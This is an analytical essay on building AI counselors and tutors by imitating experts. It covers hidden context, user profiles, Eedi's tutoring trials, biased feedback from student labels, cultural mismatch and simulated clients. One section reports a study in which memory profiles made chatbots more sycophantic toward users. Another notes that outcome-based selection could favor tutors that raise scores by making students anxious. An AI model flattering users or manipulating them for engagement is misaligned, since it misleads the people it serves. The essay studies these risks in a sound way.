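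It is unclear how much self-delusion affects a counselor built on a current language model, because this evidence comes from mathematics, small games and simulated bodies. Ortega and colleagues also note that observations often contain enough information to reveal the hidden context. If a client writes that her mother died in March, for example, the model has little left to guess. The danger is greater with people like the widower, because his answer of "fine" reveals almost nothing about his situation.

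### What good therapists vary

Therapists adjust to much more than whether a client is grieving. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, define responsiveness as behavior "affected by emerging context". They contrast it with ballistic action, which a person plans at the start and carries out regardless of what happens. Therapists respond to a client when choosing a treatment, when deciding whether to assign homework, and even halfway through a sentence. Novices sometimes come close to ballistic action when they blurt out phrases from a manual without noticing the client's state.

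In one case that Stiles and colleagues retell, a therapist sharply told an adolescent client to get his dirty shoes off the couch, and the stalled treatment began to progress. The suggested explanation was that the boy's overly permissive father had indulged him, so he needed to be told off. A model imitating the therapist without that history would learn that therapists occasionally scold clients, but not which clients this might help.

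Averages are misleading when therapists adapt to each client. In the homework example, the therapists and the imitator both assign homework in half of their sessions. A developer who compared how often they used each technique would find a perfect match, even though the therapists' choices suit every client and the imitator's suit only half.

Correlating homework with outcomes wouldn't reveal the difference either. Suppose clients do well if and only if they get the right response. With the therapists, all clients do well, whether or not they get homework. With the imitator, half of those who get homework do well, and so do half of those who don't. Homework is uncorrelated with outcomes in both cases, even though half the clients need it.

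Stiles and colleagues use this argument to explain why researchers often find no link between how much of a technique clients receive and how well they do. If therapists already give each client about the right amount, clients who get more won't do better. The correlation can even be negative if therapists use a technique most with clients who are hardest to help. *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* describes this as a problem for research and not for practice. It is also a practical problem for someone building an imitator, because statistics on what therapists do can't show whether the model does it with the right clients.

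There is some evidence that therapists adapt in this way even when they follow a manual. Stiles and colleagues cite a study of two treatments for depression in which therapists tended to use more emotional and relationship-focused techniques with clients who were overinvolved with other people, and more cognitive and behavioral techniques with clients who were underinvolved. Both groups improved about equally, which could mean that the therapists adapted well or that the mix of techniques made no difference.

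### Recording, filtering and asking

The most direct remedy is to give the model the information the therapist had. Audio would preserve the tone of voice, case notes would explain the remark about the shoes, and a profile of the user could supply some of the same background. But this helps only if the model also receives such information when people use it, and a text chatbot trained on video still can't see anyone's face. It is also unclear what to record, since *Interpersonal Competencies* points out that research has not addressed how skillful therapists choose when and how to express empathy. After an important reply, a service could ask therapists to note what they relied on, although they may not always know.

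Filtering works when a reply contains a fact the model didn't have, such as condolences to a client who never mentioned a death. It can't catch a choice between homework and talking about grief, because neither reply has to contain an unsupported fact. Showing supervisors only what the model sees helps more in this case, because a supervisor who doesn't know whether the client is grieving would probably ask.

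The model should also often ask clients what they need. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves. A good question is useful because the client's answer is informative. The model could ask, "Would you rather talk about this week, or try something practical?" If the answer points to the right response 90% of the time, a model that follows it will be right 90% of the time from its second turn, instead of 50%. The model wouldn't learn to ask this by copying the therapists in the example. They could see what the client needed, so the question never appears in their transcripts.

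A well-known cognitive therapy manual, which Stiles and colleagues quote, recommends telling patients that some trial and error is usually necessary and that a failed method will help show which one to try next. An AI could honestly tell a new client the same thing.

Asking clients what they need doesn't always work, because they can't always say. Stiles and colleagues also warn that what clients need may differ from what they want at the moment. For example, a client may demand to be looked after when the therapy is supposed to help him become more independent. The edits by British tutors and Indian crisis counselors suggest that people also tire of questions. But some of those experts may have cut a question because they already knew the answer, and a model trained on their edits wouldn't know it.

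## A tutoring trial that gives the AI the student's history

Eedi, a math platform, tested the tutoring model LearnLM under human supervision in 2025. It keeps students' quiz results, so it doesn't have to ask them what they struggled with last month. In 2026 it began a second trial with Google DeepMind in which one AI tutor receives these results and another doesn't. The trial is meant to isolate the effect of conditioning on user features, which means giving the model information about the person as an input to each reply.

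Experiments that give every AI tutor the same background information about students can't show whether that information matters. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors both received each student's mistakes on a practice test for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions exam, and students learned equally well from both. After Eedi's first trial, its chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, credited the AI's success to "extremely personalized" information about the topics each student had covered, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). She may be right, but the trial had only one AI arm, so it couldn't compare AI tutoring with and without that information.

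### Four responses to a wrong answer

Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) is the public registration of a trial planned for about 1,200 students aged 12 to 15 in ten UK schools. A computer assigns each student for the whole trial to one of four arms, which differ in what happens when the student gets a question wrong.

| Arm | Planned students | Help after a wrong answer |
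|---|---|---|
| Static content | 225 | Pre-made explanations and practice |
| AI tutor without history | 375 | Chat with an AI that receives the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception |
| AI tutor with history | 375 | The same, plus past performance, earlier misconceptions and position in the curriculum |
| Human tutor | 225 | Chat with an expert who works without AI drafts |

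Human tutors check every AI message before it goes out, and they rotate among the trial's arms from day to day so that no arm gets all the best tutors. The main outcome is the student's score on STAR Maths, adjusted for their score at the start. STAR Maths is a standardized test that adapts its difficulty to the student's answers.

Eedi's *Launched*, the post announcing the trial, gives a larger number of students (1,525) and a length of 12 weeks, while the registered dates span 10. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early October.

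According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, the history given to the AI includes how the student responded to earlier tutoring and which topics they are likely to struggle with next. The AI does not receive the student's name, age, gender or ethnicity.

It is less clear whether the supervising tutors also see the student's history. The launch post says the extra information should help "the tutor" find the right level of difficulty, and the published text still contains an editorial query about whether this means the AI, the human or both. If the tutors see the history, a difference between the two AI arms will partly reflect better editing by the tutors. If they don't, they may remove a reference to last month's mistakes because they can't tell whether it is true.

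Supervision could also hide a benefit of giving the AI the student's history. When the AI without the history drafts a question that is too hard for a struggling student, a tutor may simplify it, and the student then learns as much as one whose AI used the history to draft an easier question. The share of drafts that tutors edit in each arm would help to reveal this, but the registration doesn't list it as an outcome.

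### How small a difference the trial can detect

Eedi Labs made the two AI arms the largest because it prioritized comparing them. If giving the AI the student's history raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th, the trial has a 58.6% chance of detecting the effect, according to its registration. This chance, known as the trial's power, rises to 99.2% for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

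The first figure may be optimistic. If factors such as the starting score explain half the variation in final scores, as assumed in the registration, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level with 375 students per arm has only about 49% power. With 1,525 students divided in the planned proportions, each AI arm would have about 477, and the power would be about 59%.

Either way, the trial could easily miss an effect of 0.1, and there are reasons to expect a small one. The AI without history already has information about which misconception the student probably has, so the history can only add to that. Ten or twelve weeks may also be too short for a benefit to appear. An earlier two-year trial of Eedi's whole platform, with 3,448 students, showed no clear difference from the comparison schools after six months, but a benefit of 0.17 standard deviations after twelve.

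With 375 students per arm, the 95% interval around an estimate of zero would run from about −0.1 to +0.1, so a result near zero would not show that the history is useless. Secondary measures, such as success on a similar question right after the chat, may be more sensitive because students will generate many such results, but they are also closer to what the tutor has just taught.

Eedi is running or supporting other trials, but they won't answer this question. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a trial in 28 UK schools for the 2026–27 school year. It compares year groups that use Eedi's AI dialogues with year groups that don't, but doesn't vary what the AI is given about a student. Goel does plan to report separate results for low-income students and for students who start at different levels. The average in Eedi's own trial could hide differences between these groups.

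### From a profile to a reply

A developer can condition a model on a profile through the prompt or by changing the model's parameters. Eedi puts the student's history in the prompt as text, ahead of the conversation, and leaves the parameters unchanged. If the history shows that a student has confused factors with multiples three times, how the model responds depends on its instructions and on what it learned about students in earlier training.

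The other way is to include profiles in training. Each recorded conversation then comes with the profile of the student or client, and the model learns to predict the expert's reply from both. Ordinary behavior cloning estimates

π(reply | conversation),

and cloning with features estimates

π(reply | conversation, profile).

Only this second method can teach the model how the experts adapted to different people. A feature that predicts the expert's reply lowers the loss. In the example of therapists who assigned homework to half their clients, the best possible log loss on that choice was 0.69, and an intake flag that was right 80% of the time lowers it to 0.50. With enough data, an extra feature can't raise the best possible loss, because the model can learn to ignore it.

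### Two thousand transcripts, a thousand profiles

Getting enough data is hard. Suppose a counseling service has 2,000 transcripts and knows five yes-or-no facts about each client, such as whether the client lives alone or has recently lost someone. Five facts make 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles, and ten make 1,024.

The last column of the table shows the typical error (one standard error) in estimating the share of clients with a given profile who get homework from their therapists, using only those clients' transcripts and assuming the true share is half.

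| Facts about each client | Profiles | Transcripts per profile | Typical error in the share given homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2,000 | 1 point |
| 5 | 32 | About 62 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 2 | 36 points |

With two transcripts, the service may find that therapists assigned homework to none, half or all of these clients, and it can't tell whether that result is reliable. Even if clients were equally likely to have any of the 1,024 profiles, about 145 profiles would have no transcript by chance.

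Real profiles are less evenly spread. If each of five unrelated facts is true of one client in five, the service can expect 2,000 × 0.2⁵ = 0.64 clients for whom all five are true. People with several problems at once are often the ones who most need a reply that accounts for them all.

A neural network can estimate the effect of living alone from everyone who lives alone and the effect of bereavement from everyone bereaved, then combine the two instead of learning each profile separately. With ten facts, each true of half the clients, each estimate would compare about 1,000 clients with about 1,000 others, which is plenty. But this works only if the effects combine in a simple way.

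Suppose the few older clients in the university's records were mature students who liked practical tips, and the bereaved clients were mostly 20-year-olds who had lost a grandparent and wanted a word of sympathy before getting back to their exams. A model that combines these patterns would offer the 58-year-old widower a word of sympathy and a practical tip. It would have learned correctly from both groups without learning how to talk to a man who has lost his wife.

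If nobody in the records was over 30, the model has to extrapolate, because the records don't show how a reply to a 58-year-old should differ. The model may treat the widower as a student, extend a trend it found between ages 18 and 30, or draw on what it learned about widowers before it was trained on counseling transcripts. That earlier training could lead to a sensible reply or a cliché.

A profile at least lets the service count how many past clients resembled a new one and send people with few matches to a human. The service should compare clients on only a handful of features that matter, because with ten or more, nearly everyone looks unlike any past client.

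### Facts the expert never had

Computers can store more about a student than any tutor knows. According to Black Enterprise, even master tutors seldom begin a session with a student's complete history in mind. This makes the history an appealing input for an AI tutor, but it creates a problem if the AI learns by imitating human tutors.

Suppose tutors chose each reply from the conversation alone. Then two students who had typed the same words would have received the same range of replies, whatever their histories, and

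π(reply | conversation, history) = π(reply | conversation).

A model that perfectly imitated these tutors would ignore the student's history, because none of them used it. Adding the history to their old transcripts therefore can't teach the model how a good tutor would use it.

The model may still find a pattern. For example, students with weak results may tend to log on in the evening, when a brisk tutor is on duty. The model would then learn to be brisk with those students. The correlation is real, but the staff schedule causes it.

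Some correlations are more useful. A therapist may never read the form on which a client reports sleeping badly, but she can see that he is exhausted and slow down. If her face-to-face sessions become training data, the model can use the answer on the form in place of what she saw. It would learn to slow down with clients who report poor sleep, which is roughly what she would want. It would also slow down with a client who sleeps badly because of a new baby but is otherwise in high spirits, though she would have noticed the difference.

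A better approach is to show experts the profile when they write or correct replies, so that their choices can depend on it and the model can learn how to use it. If the supervising tutors in Eedi's trial see the student's history, their edits in that arm could provide such training data. If they don't see it, training on their edits could teach the model to leave out the personal details it was given.

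### Choosing the next problem

The best evidence that information about a student can improve learning comes from a system that adapts which problem the student gets next, not how the tutor talks. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student could use the same AI chatbot. Half the students, picked at random, got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and the other half got problems that an algorithm chose for them.

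The algorithm describes each student by three numbers: how well they perform at the start of a topic, how well they could eventually perform, and how fast they learn. It first estimates these from a survey and the student's work on earlier topics. After each problem, a language model counts the student's serious attempts and rates their chat with the tutor, and the algorithm uses both to revise its estimates. In the chat, repeatedly demanding the answer is a different signal from asking how two commands differ. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, finds the one with the highest predicted performance, and assigns the first problem in that sequence.

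Students with adaptive sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an in-person written exam taken without AI. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, which seems high for a change in the order of exercises. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, after exclusions for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

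The trial was large and its outcome measure demanding, and I know of no comparable result for a profile that changes a tutor's replies. But fitting problems to individuals may not explain the whole gain, because the adaptive sequence can also contain a different mix of easy and hard problems from the fixed one. Giving some students a sequence that the algorithm had chosen for someone else would separate the two explanations.

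The algorithm also plans for the highest performance rather than imitating a good teacher's choice of problem, so it combines user features with outcome optimization. It controls only the difficulty of the next problem, on a four-level scale, which leaves much less room for flattery or pressure than free conversation does.

### Labels that change the feedback

When a profile does change what a model writes, the change can make the help worse. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four language models released in 2023 and 2024 comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They kept each essay the same but added one sentence to the prompt describing the student, for example as Hispanic, unmotivated or below academic standards.

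The comments changed in familiar ways depending on how the prompt described the student. Feedback for English language learners focused on spelling and grammar and contained less about evidence and argument. Students described as Black received more praise and less criticism. Feedback for "unmotivated" students was chummier, with more uses of "let's" and "love", while "motivated" students received more direct suggestions for improving the same essay.

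Tan and colleagues measured the shift by finding the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label and counting how often they appeared. For English language learners, these words rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted. For Black students, they rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose words that were common in the same feedback where they counted them. The word lists are more convincing evidence of stereotyping than the percentages. No student received the feedback, so the study can't show how much the changes would affect learning.

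Some adjustment may also be welcome, since a teacher might reasonably explain a grammar rule more fully to someone who is learning English. But the essays already showed how well each student wrote, and the label often had about ten times as much influence on the wording as the student's real characteristics or the quality of the essay.

Training on experts wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students too much praise and too little substantive criticism. A model that imitates teachers without knowing a student's race would tend to learn a blend of how they treat all students. If it were given race as a feature, it could learn to reproduce the difference in treatment, which would improve its log loss.

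Eedi withholds students' identity from its AI for this reason, according to the Mr Barton Maths podcast's *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*, which links to the study. This precaution is sensible but covers only part of the problem. The label "Does not meet academic standards" contains no information about identity, yet it also made the feedback shorter, more disapproving and more concerned with errors. In Eedi's trial, the AI with history receives the same kind of information in more detail. That history is useful when it identifies a mistake to work on, such as adding denominators in three of the last four fraction questions, but a low average mostly risks lowering the tutor's expectations.

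### Memories that make a model agreeable

A profile can also consist of what the user told the model earlier. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 American college students to use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models questions about personal conflicts, with and without a student's chat history or a short memory profile drawn from it. A language model judged whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

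With the memory profile, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with the profile, but Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full chat history. It also became 15% more agreeable after made-up conversations unrelated to the user, so part of its increase may have come from the length of the input rather than from information about the user.

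Two of the models also explained political topics. Their explanations became more one-sided, moving toward the participant's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views.

A counseling service would want the opposite in some sessions. If a client has complained about his sister for six weeks, a therapist who remembers all of it may be well placed to ask him how she would describe their arguments. The study tested general chatbots, which developers commonly train partly on people's ratings, so the memory may have strengthened an existing tendency to please. An AI trained to imitate therapists might not have that tendency, but nobody has run the same test on one.

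### Keeping test scores out of the objective

All of these side effects can occur in a model that wasn't trained to maximize its effect on users. Conditioning a model on a user's profile is a separate choice from optimizing it for outcomes. The loss in behavior cloning doesn't depend on what happens after the reply, even when the model's input includes a profile.

This separation is easy to lose, however, first through the profile's contents. Eedi's history includes how a student responded to earlier tutoring. If it shows that he stayed longest when the tutor joked with him, and the prompt asks the model to keep him engaged, the model can pursue engagement within the conversation even though no training has rewarded it. Eedi describes the added information as a way to find the right level of difficulty and "keep the student engaged". Keeping a bored 13-year-old working on fractions is a decent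 aim, but it concerns his behavior and comes from the instructions.

Outcomes also shape the tutor when developers use them to decide which features to keep. Suppose Eedi finds that students score higher when the tutor has their history, and adopts that version. Eedi would have selected the model with the larger measured effect on students, even though neither model was trained on the scores. With only two candidates, this is a weak form of outcome optimization. A company that tried every combination of ten features and kept the one with the highest scores would be choosing among 1,024 versions of the tutor, and could select one that raised scores by making students anxious.

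Such a search can also favor a version by chance. If the company tested each of ten equally good versions on 375 students, under the same assumptions as Eedi's registration, the top-scoring version would still beat the average by about 0.06 standard deviations. That is more than half the effect that Eedi's trial has a roughly even chance of detecting.

How much this matters depends on which outcome the trial measures. A tutor can't easily raise a student's score on an independent math test, taken weeks later without help, by flattering him, but approval ratings and time spent in the app are much easier to raise without teaching the student anything.

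A developer can also select features without using outcomes. Experts can say which facts would change their replies, and the developer can check, on transcripts held back from training, whether those facts help predict the replies of experts who saw them. The developer would then use test scores only to withdraw features that leave students worse off. However, this method would miss features that help students for reasons no tutor has noticed.

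## Sierra Leone classrooms and other cultures missing from the training data

Giving a model a user's profile helps little if the model has learned nothing about people like that user. This gap often appears when developers take a helping system to a country or community whose practitioners contributed little to its training. Cultural shift is a form of client shift in which people's language, beliefs or customs differ from those in the expert records.

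### Eight weeks with Gemini in Port Loko

In late 2025, Google tested an AI tutor called Guided Learning in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The tutor, a feature of the Gemini chatbot, asks questions that lead students to an answer. Fab AI, an education technology organization, led the evaluation, and the results appear in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026).

The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 math classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly picked about half the classes to use Gemini instead of ordinary lessons in two of their four weekly math periods. This came to 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, or 12 hours. Students using Gemini shared a tablet or computer in pairs, with one typing while the other took notes. The remaining classes kept their usual lessons. An outside company wrote the tests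 and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini.

Students in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, after adjustment for their starting scores in math and reading. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from almost no effect (0.027) to nearly half a standard deviation (0.488). Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.216 and not statistically significant, but adjusting makes sense because the Gemini classes had started slightly behind.

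Students who were already good at math gained the most. The fitted model predicts a gain of 0.25 for a student with an average starting score, about 0.45 for one who started a standard deviation higher, and about 0.06 for one who started a standard deviation lower. An appendix also shows that grade 8 students gained about 0.35, while grade 7 students did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (−0.078). Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, too few to conclude that Gemini lowered those students' scores, but the overall gain clearly came from grade 8.

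Reading ability had no such influence, which is surprising because 11 teachers said students had trouble reading and writing. This may be because weak readers usually had a partner, as nine teachers described pairing stronger students with weaker ones.

### What the teachers supplied

The trial can't show whether copying tutors from one culture works in another, because Gemini is a general model with a tutoring feature, not a pure imitator. The comparison classes also had no tablets, so the gain may partly come from working in pairs or from novelty. Teachers in every focus group described students' excitement, and some students rushed to class.

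Local teachers also did much of the adapting. In a one-day training session, they learned to write the opening prompts and to include the grade and the class's location in Sierra Leone. They introduced each topic, walked around helping pairs who were stuck, and led a discussion afterwards. When Gemini switched from whole numbers to angles, a teacher told the students to type the topic again.

One teacher in Sierra Leone described how Gemini's praise confused students. A teacher there might respond to a right answer with "Correct, can we clap for her?" When Gemini wrote "Exactly!", students asked what it meant, and the teacher explained that Gemini was congratulating them. The teacher knew both customs and could clear up the misunderstanding in a few seconds, but a client using a therapy app alone would have nobody to ask.

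Math tutoring probably also transfers across cultures better than counseling does. The answer to a math problem is the same in Port Loko and in London, even if the examples and the praise need changing. The right reply to someone who has quarreled with his father depends much more on what fathers and sons in his culture expect of each other.

### Fluent but foreign

Gemini's "Exactly!" was correct English, but the students weren't used to hearing the word as praise. Translating a model's replies may not solve this kind of problem. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared how language models and people from three cultural groups express emotions toward others. The models matched people poorly, and for Latin American users the match could be worse in Spanish than in English. A support chatbot that expresses too much warmth and closeness may seem intrusive to people who expect more reserve,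 according to the paper.

In *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025) rewrote English conversations about emotional events to fit Korean life, adding ideas such as *jeong*, roughly an attachment that grows between people over time, and *han*, a lasting sorrow mixed with resentment. Leading multilingual models consistently did worse on the Korean conversations than on the English originals, while EXAONE, a model built mainly for Korean, gave more culturally appropriate replies. The researchers chose conversations that were easy to adapt culturally, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday Korean conversation.

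The natural remedy is to train the AI on the work of local practitioners. *CARE* (Gal, 2026) describes models trained on counselors' own conversations in languages with little training text. These models suggested replies closer to what the counselors wrote than general models did, in both meaning and strategy. This is good evidence that cloning can pick up a local style. It doesn't show that clients did better, and the counselors' clients may not represent everyone who speaks the language.

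### A crisis number in another country

Cultural shift can also lead chatbots to give people in crisis phone numbers for the wrong country. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbot apps with messages from a simulated user who became increasingly suicidal. Scienceline reports that 23 of the apps recommended emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for a different country. According to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most of the wrong numbers were American, and only just over half of the apps could give the right one even after the user told them the location.

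A model that imitates excellent counselors can easily learn to give some clients the wrong crisis number. If every recorded client was in the United States, the counselors were always right to direct someone in danger to the American crisis line, and the log loss rewards the model for reproducing that number. The model would then give the same number to a client in Kraków.

Giving a client a crisis line for the wrong country is the easiest failure of cultural shift to fix, because a service can look up the number in a directory instead of learning it by imitation. If it doesn't know the client's country, it can ask. OpenAI has a help page on crisis lines, drafted with experts from ThroughLine, with separate directions for people inside and outside the United States. A correct number isn't always enough, because a model trained at an American university may also recommend the campus counseling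 center to a client who lives where there is nothing like it.

### Advice about a father

A model's assumptions about families are harder to correct. Suppose a 26-year-old woman writes to a chatbot that her father has forbidden her to take a job in another city, and that she has stopped sleeping. The chatbot learned from American therapists, so it replies that she is an adult and could practice setting boundaries with him. She answers that if she leaves, the relatives will blame her mother. The chatbot tells her that she isn't responsible for other people's feelings. She writes "ok thank you" and closes the app without saying whether she can use the advice.

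Both replies might have suited many of the clients in the transcripts. A counselor who knew families like hers might have asked whom her father listens to, because an uncle could perhaps raise the matter without forcing her to choose between the job and her family. If no therapist in the records asked that question, the imitator is unlikely to generate it. On the Indian crisis line, a counselor could at least have deleted the remark about her mother before sending the reply.

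In interviews for *The Typing Cure* (2024), users of general chatbots said the recommendations often felt like translations of stereotypically American responses. Some said prayer would have been a more appropriate suggestion for them. These interviews predate today's models, which may do better.

Switching to a model from another country may not help much. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that American values persist in Chinese language models. It also describes an earlier comparison which concluded that American models express individualist values and Chinese ones collectivist values. That study's only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, who served as stand-ins for Westerners. Both studies concern values in general, and there doesn't appear to be a direct comparison of counseling models trained on Chinese, Indian and Western sessions, which would be a much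 better test of whose experts an imitator should copy.

### Telling the model about the culture

*Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of culture-aware support, and it uses prompts instead of new training. Its data set, CultureCare, is built from 462 Reddit posts by people in distress who identified with Arabic, Chinese, German or Jewish culture. Annotators from the poster's culture marked where each post expressed distress and where it referred to the culture, for example to a norm about obeying parents.

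The researchers then had three small language models reply to the posts under five sets of instructions. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for its understanding of the poster's culture and social situation. These are the averages over the four cultures:

| Instructions to the model | Aya-Expanse-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as a Reddit user | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
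| Play someone from the poster's culture | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Follow cross-cultural counseling guidelines | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Use the annotators' notes on the post | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| All three together | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that role-play alone is not enough, and the combination does outperform role-play alone with every model. They also write that role-play does worse than either the guidelines or the notes, but the scores for Llama show the reverse.

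The automatic scores particularly favor the guidelines, because the researchers took both the guidelines and the scoring criteria from the same inventory of counseling skills. A model given the guidelines has a version of the marking scheme and should score higher. Results for the German posts suggest that the scores also partly measure how visible the cultural content is, even though a reply to a German about a failing relationship may not need to show knowledge of Germany. Every model's baseline was lowest on these posts, and the combined prompt barely changed Qwen's score and slightly lowered Llama's.

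Human raters provide a better check. The researchers recruited two people from each culture and asked them to choose the best reply to 30 posts for each model. For cultural awareness, the combined prompt won in eight of the 12 combinations of model and culture, and the annotators' notes alone won in the other four. The result is consistent, though two raters can't represent a whole culture.

Both winning prompts include notes by someone who shares the poster's culture and has read the post. A live service would need a person to write these notes while the client waits, or a model that could write them itself. A model that could do this reliably would already have solved much of the problem.

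Two psychologists with experience in online emotional support also reviewed 200 replies. They agreed that the models' replies added no new distress in 80% of cases, compared with 28% for replies by Reddit users. Replies from anonymous strangers are an easy standard to beat, and nobody compared the models with counselors. The study covers only single replies. The woman who wanted to take the job might have forgiven a first reply about boundaries if the second had taken her mother seriously.

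### Adapted therapy without AI

Psychologists have long adapted treatments to clients' cultures by changing the language, the examples, the goals or the explanation of the illness. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) pooled 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95% of whom were not European American. Adapted treatments did better than unadapted versions of the same treatment by 0.52 standard deviations, which puts the average client in adapted treatment ahead of about 70% of clients in the unadapted version.

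Other estimates are less impressive. *A two-way street* summarizes earlier meta-analyses, in which the benefit ranged from 0.21 to 0.46 compared with a mix of unadapted treatments, placebos, waiting lists and usual care. It criticizes the underlying studies for small samples and for outcome measures that may not be valid across cultures. For example, a depression questionnaire that asks about sadness could miss improvement in clients from a culture where people with depression mainly report headaches.

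*The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* reports a benefit of 0.72 for depression when adapted therapy is compared with control conditions. The calculation excluded a study that compared adapted with unadapted therapy, because that study was of poor quality. The 0.72 therefore shows that adapted therapy helps, but not whether it helps more than unadapted therapy.

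Results also differ by the problem treated. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* covers 16 articles with 4,787 participants. Anxiety fell by 0.86 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.66, while the improvements in depression and post-traumatic stress were not statistically significant.

The reviews give developers little guidance on which changes help. *Cultural Adaptations to the Assessment and Treatment of Trauma Experiences* reports that many studies don't fully describe what the therapists changed. In *Promising Directions*, a review of programs for people with advanced cancer, trials that adapted more than the language did significantly better only on quality of life. For some purposes, a good translation may be most of what people need.

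This evidence supports adapting an AI helper, but the benefit may be larger or smaller than in trials with human therapists. A therapist using an unadapted manual can still notice a client's discomfort and change course, so a chatbot that can't do this might gain more from adaptation. Harper Shehadeh, Heim and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders*, likewise argue that adaptation is especially important for self-help programs with little or no therapist contact. But some of the benefit in human trials may come from having a therapist who shares the client's background, which a chatbot can't honestly claim to do.

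### When the label is wrong about the individual

The main objection to adapting by culture is that a model can respond to a cultural label instead of the person. One theme in the Arabic posts in CultureCare was religion taking precedence over mental health. One poster complained that people blamed the poster's feelings on not praying. A model that had learned to recommend prayer to Arabic users would repeat what had already hurt this poster. The same advice would have pleased some participants in *The Typing Cure*.

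We can infer fairly little about an individual from even a real difference between cultures. Suppose the wish to involve one's family in decisions follows a bell curve in each of two cultures, with equal spread and averages half a standard deviation apart. A model recommends involving the family to everyone in the culture with the higher average and to nobody in the other. If the recommendation suits only people whose wish is stronger than the midpoint between the averages, the model will be right for about 60% of people, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With averages a full standard deviation apart, it will be right for 69%.

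People within a country also differ in ways that a national label misses. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the US, the UK and five other European countries about using AI for emotional support. Adoption ranged from 20% to 59% between countries. But when the researchers separated the effects of country from those of demographics such as age, religion and marriage, socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor of positive attitudes. A developer who adapted only to nationality could easily overlook class, though the survey measured what people think of AI support, not which replies help them.

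The CultureCare results offer an alternative to the label, since the annotators' notes describe what a particular person wrote about their own circumstances. Some therapists use a similar approach. *Parent Explanatory Model Personalization as a Method of Reducing Risk* applies it to families in treatment for young children's behavior problems. An explanatory model is a person's own account of what is wrong, what caused it and what might help. The therapist fits the treatment to the parent's account instead of inferring one from the family's ethnicity.

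A chatbot could do the same with the woman whose father has forbidden her to take the job. It could ask whom she normally talks to about such decisions. If she names an uncle, they can discuss how to approach him. If she says she has already signed the contract and only wants to know how to tell her father, the American advice about boundaries may be what she needs.

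## Simulated clients as a test before deployment

Developers can test a model on simulated clients, including kinds of people missing from the expert records, such as a woman whose father forbids her to take a job. One language model plays the client from a written description, and the model under test plays the helper. Developers can describe any client and repeat the conversation many times without putting a real person at risk. This tests for client shift only to the extent that the simulated client responds as a real one would.

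Early simulated clients mostly didn't behave like real ones. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they usually open up too quickly, accept any new interpretation the therapist offers, and resolve their central problem within one session. Trainee counselors who practice on them don't meet realistic resistance, and an AI helper tested on them looks better than it is.

### Building a client who holds back

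The simplest way to simulate a client is to put the whole description of the client in the prompt. Because the model then has every fact from the start, it tends to mention a painful childhood memory as readily as last night's bad sleep. PatientAct, built by Sabour and colleagues, controls which facts the model receives at each turn.

A simulated client starts with a detailed profile. It covers the client's age, occupation and family status, as well as the current problem, what triggered it, what made the client vulnerable, what keeps the problem going and what strengths might help. It also describes the client's beliefs, ways of coping and expectations of other people. One example is Sofia, a student who works part-time in food service and has been sleeping badly and crying. When she was 13, she told a caregiver she was overwhelmed, and the caregiver told her she was being dramatic. She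 now hints at her distress to test how people react and withdraws if they seem dismissive.

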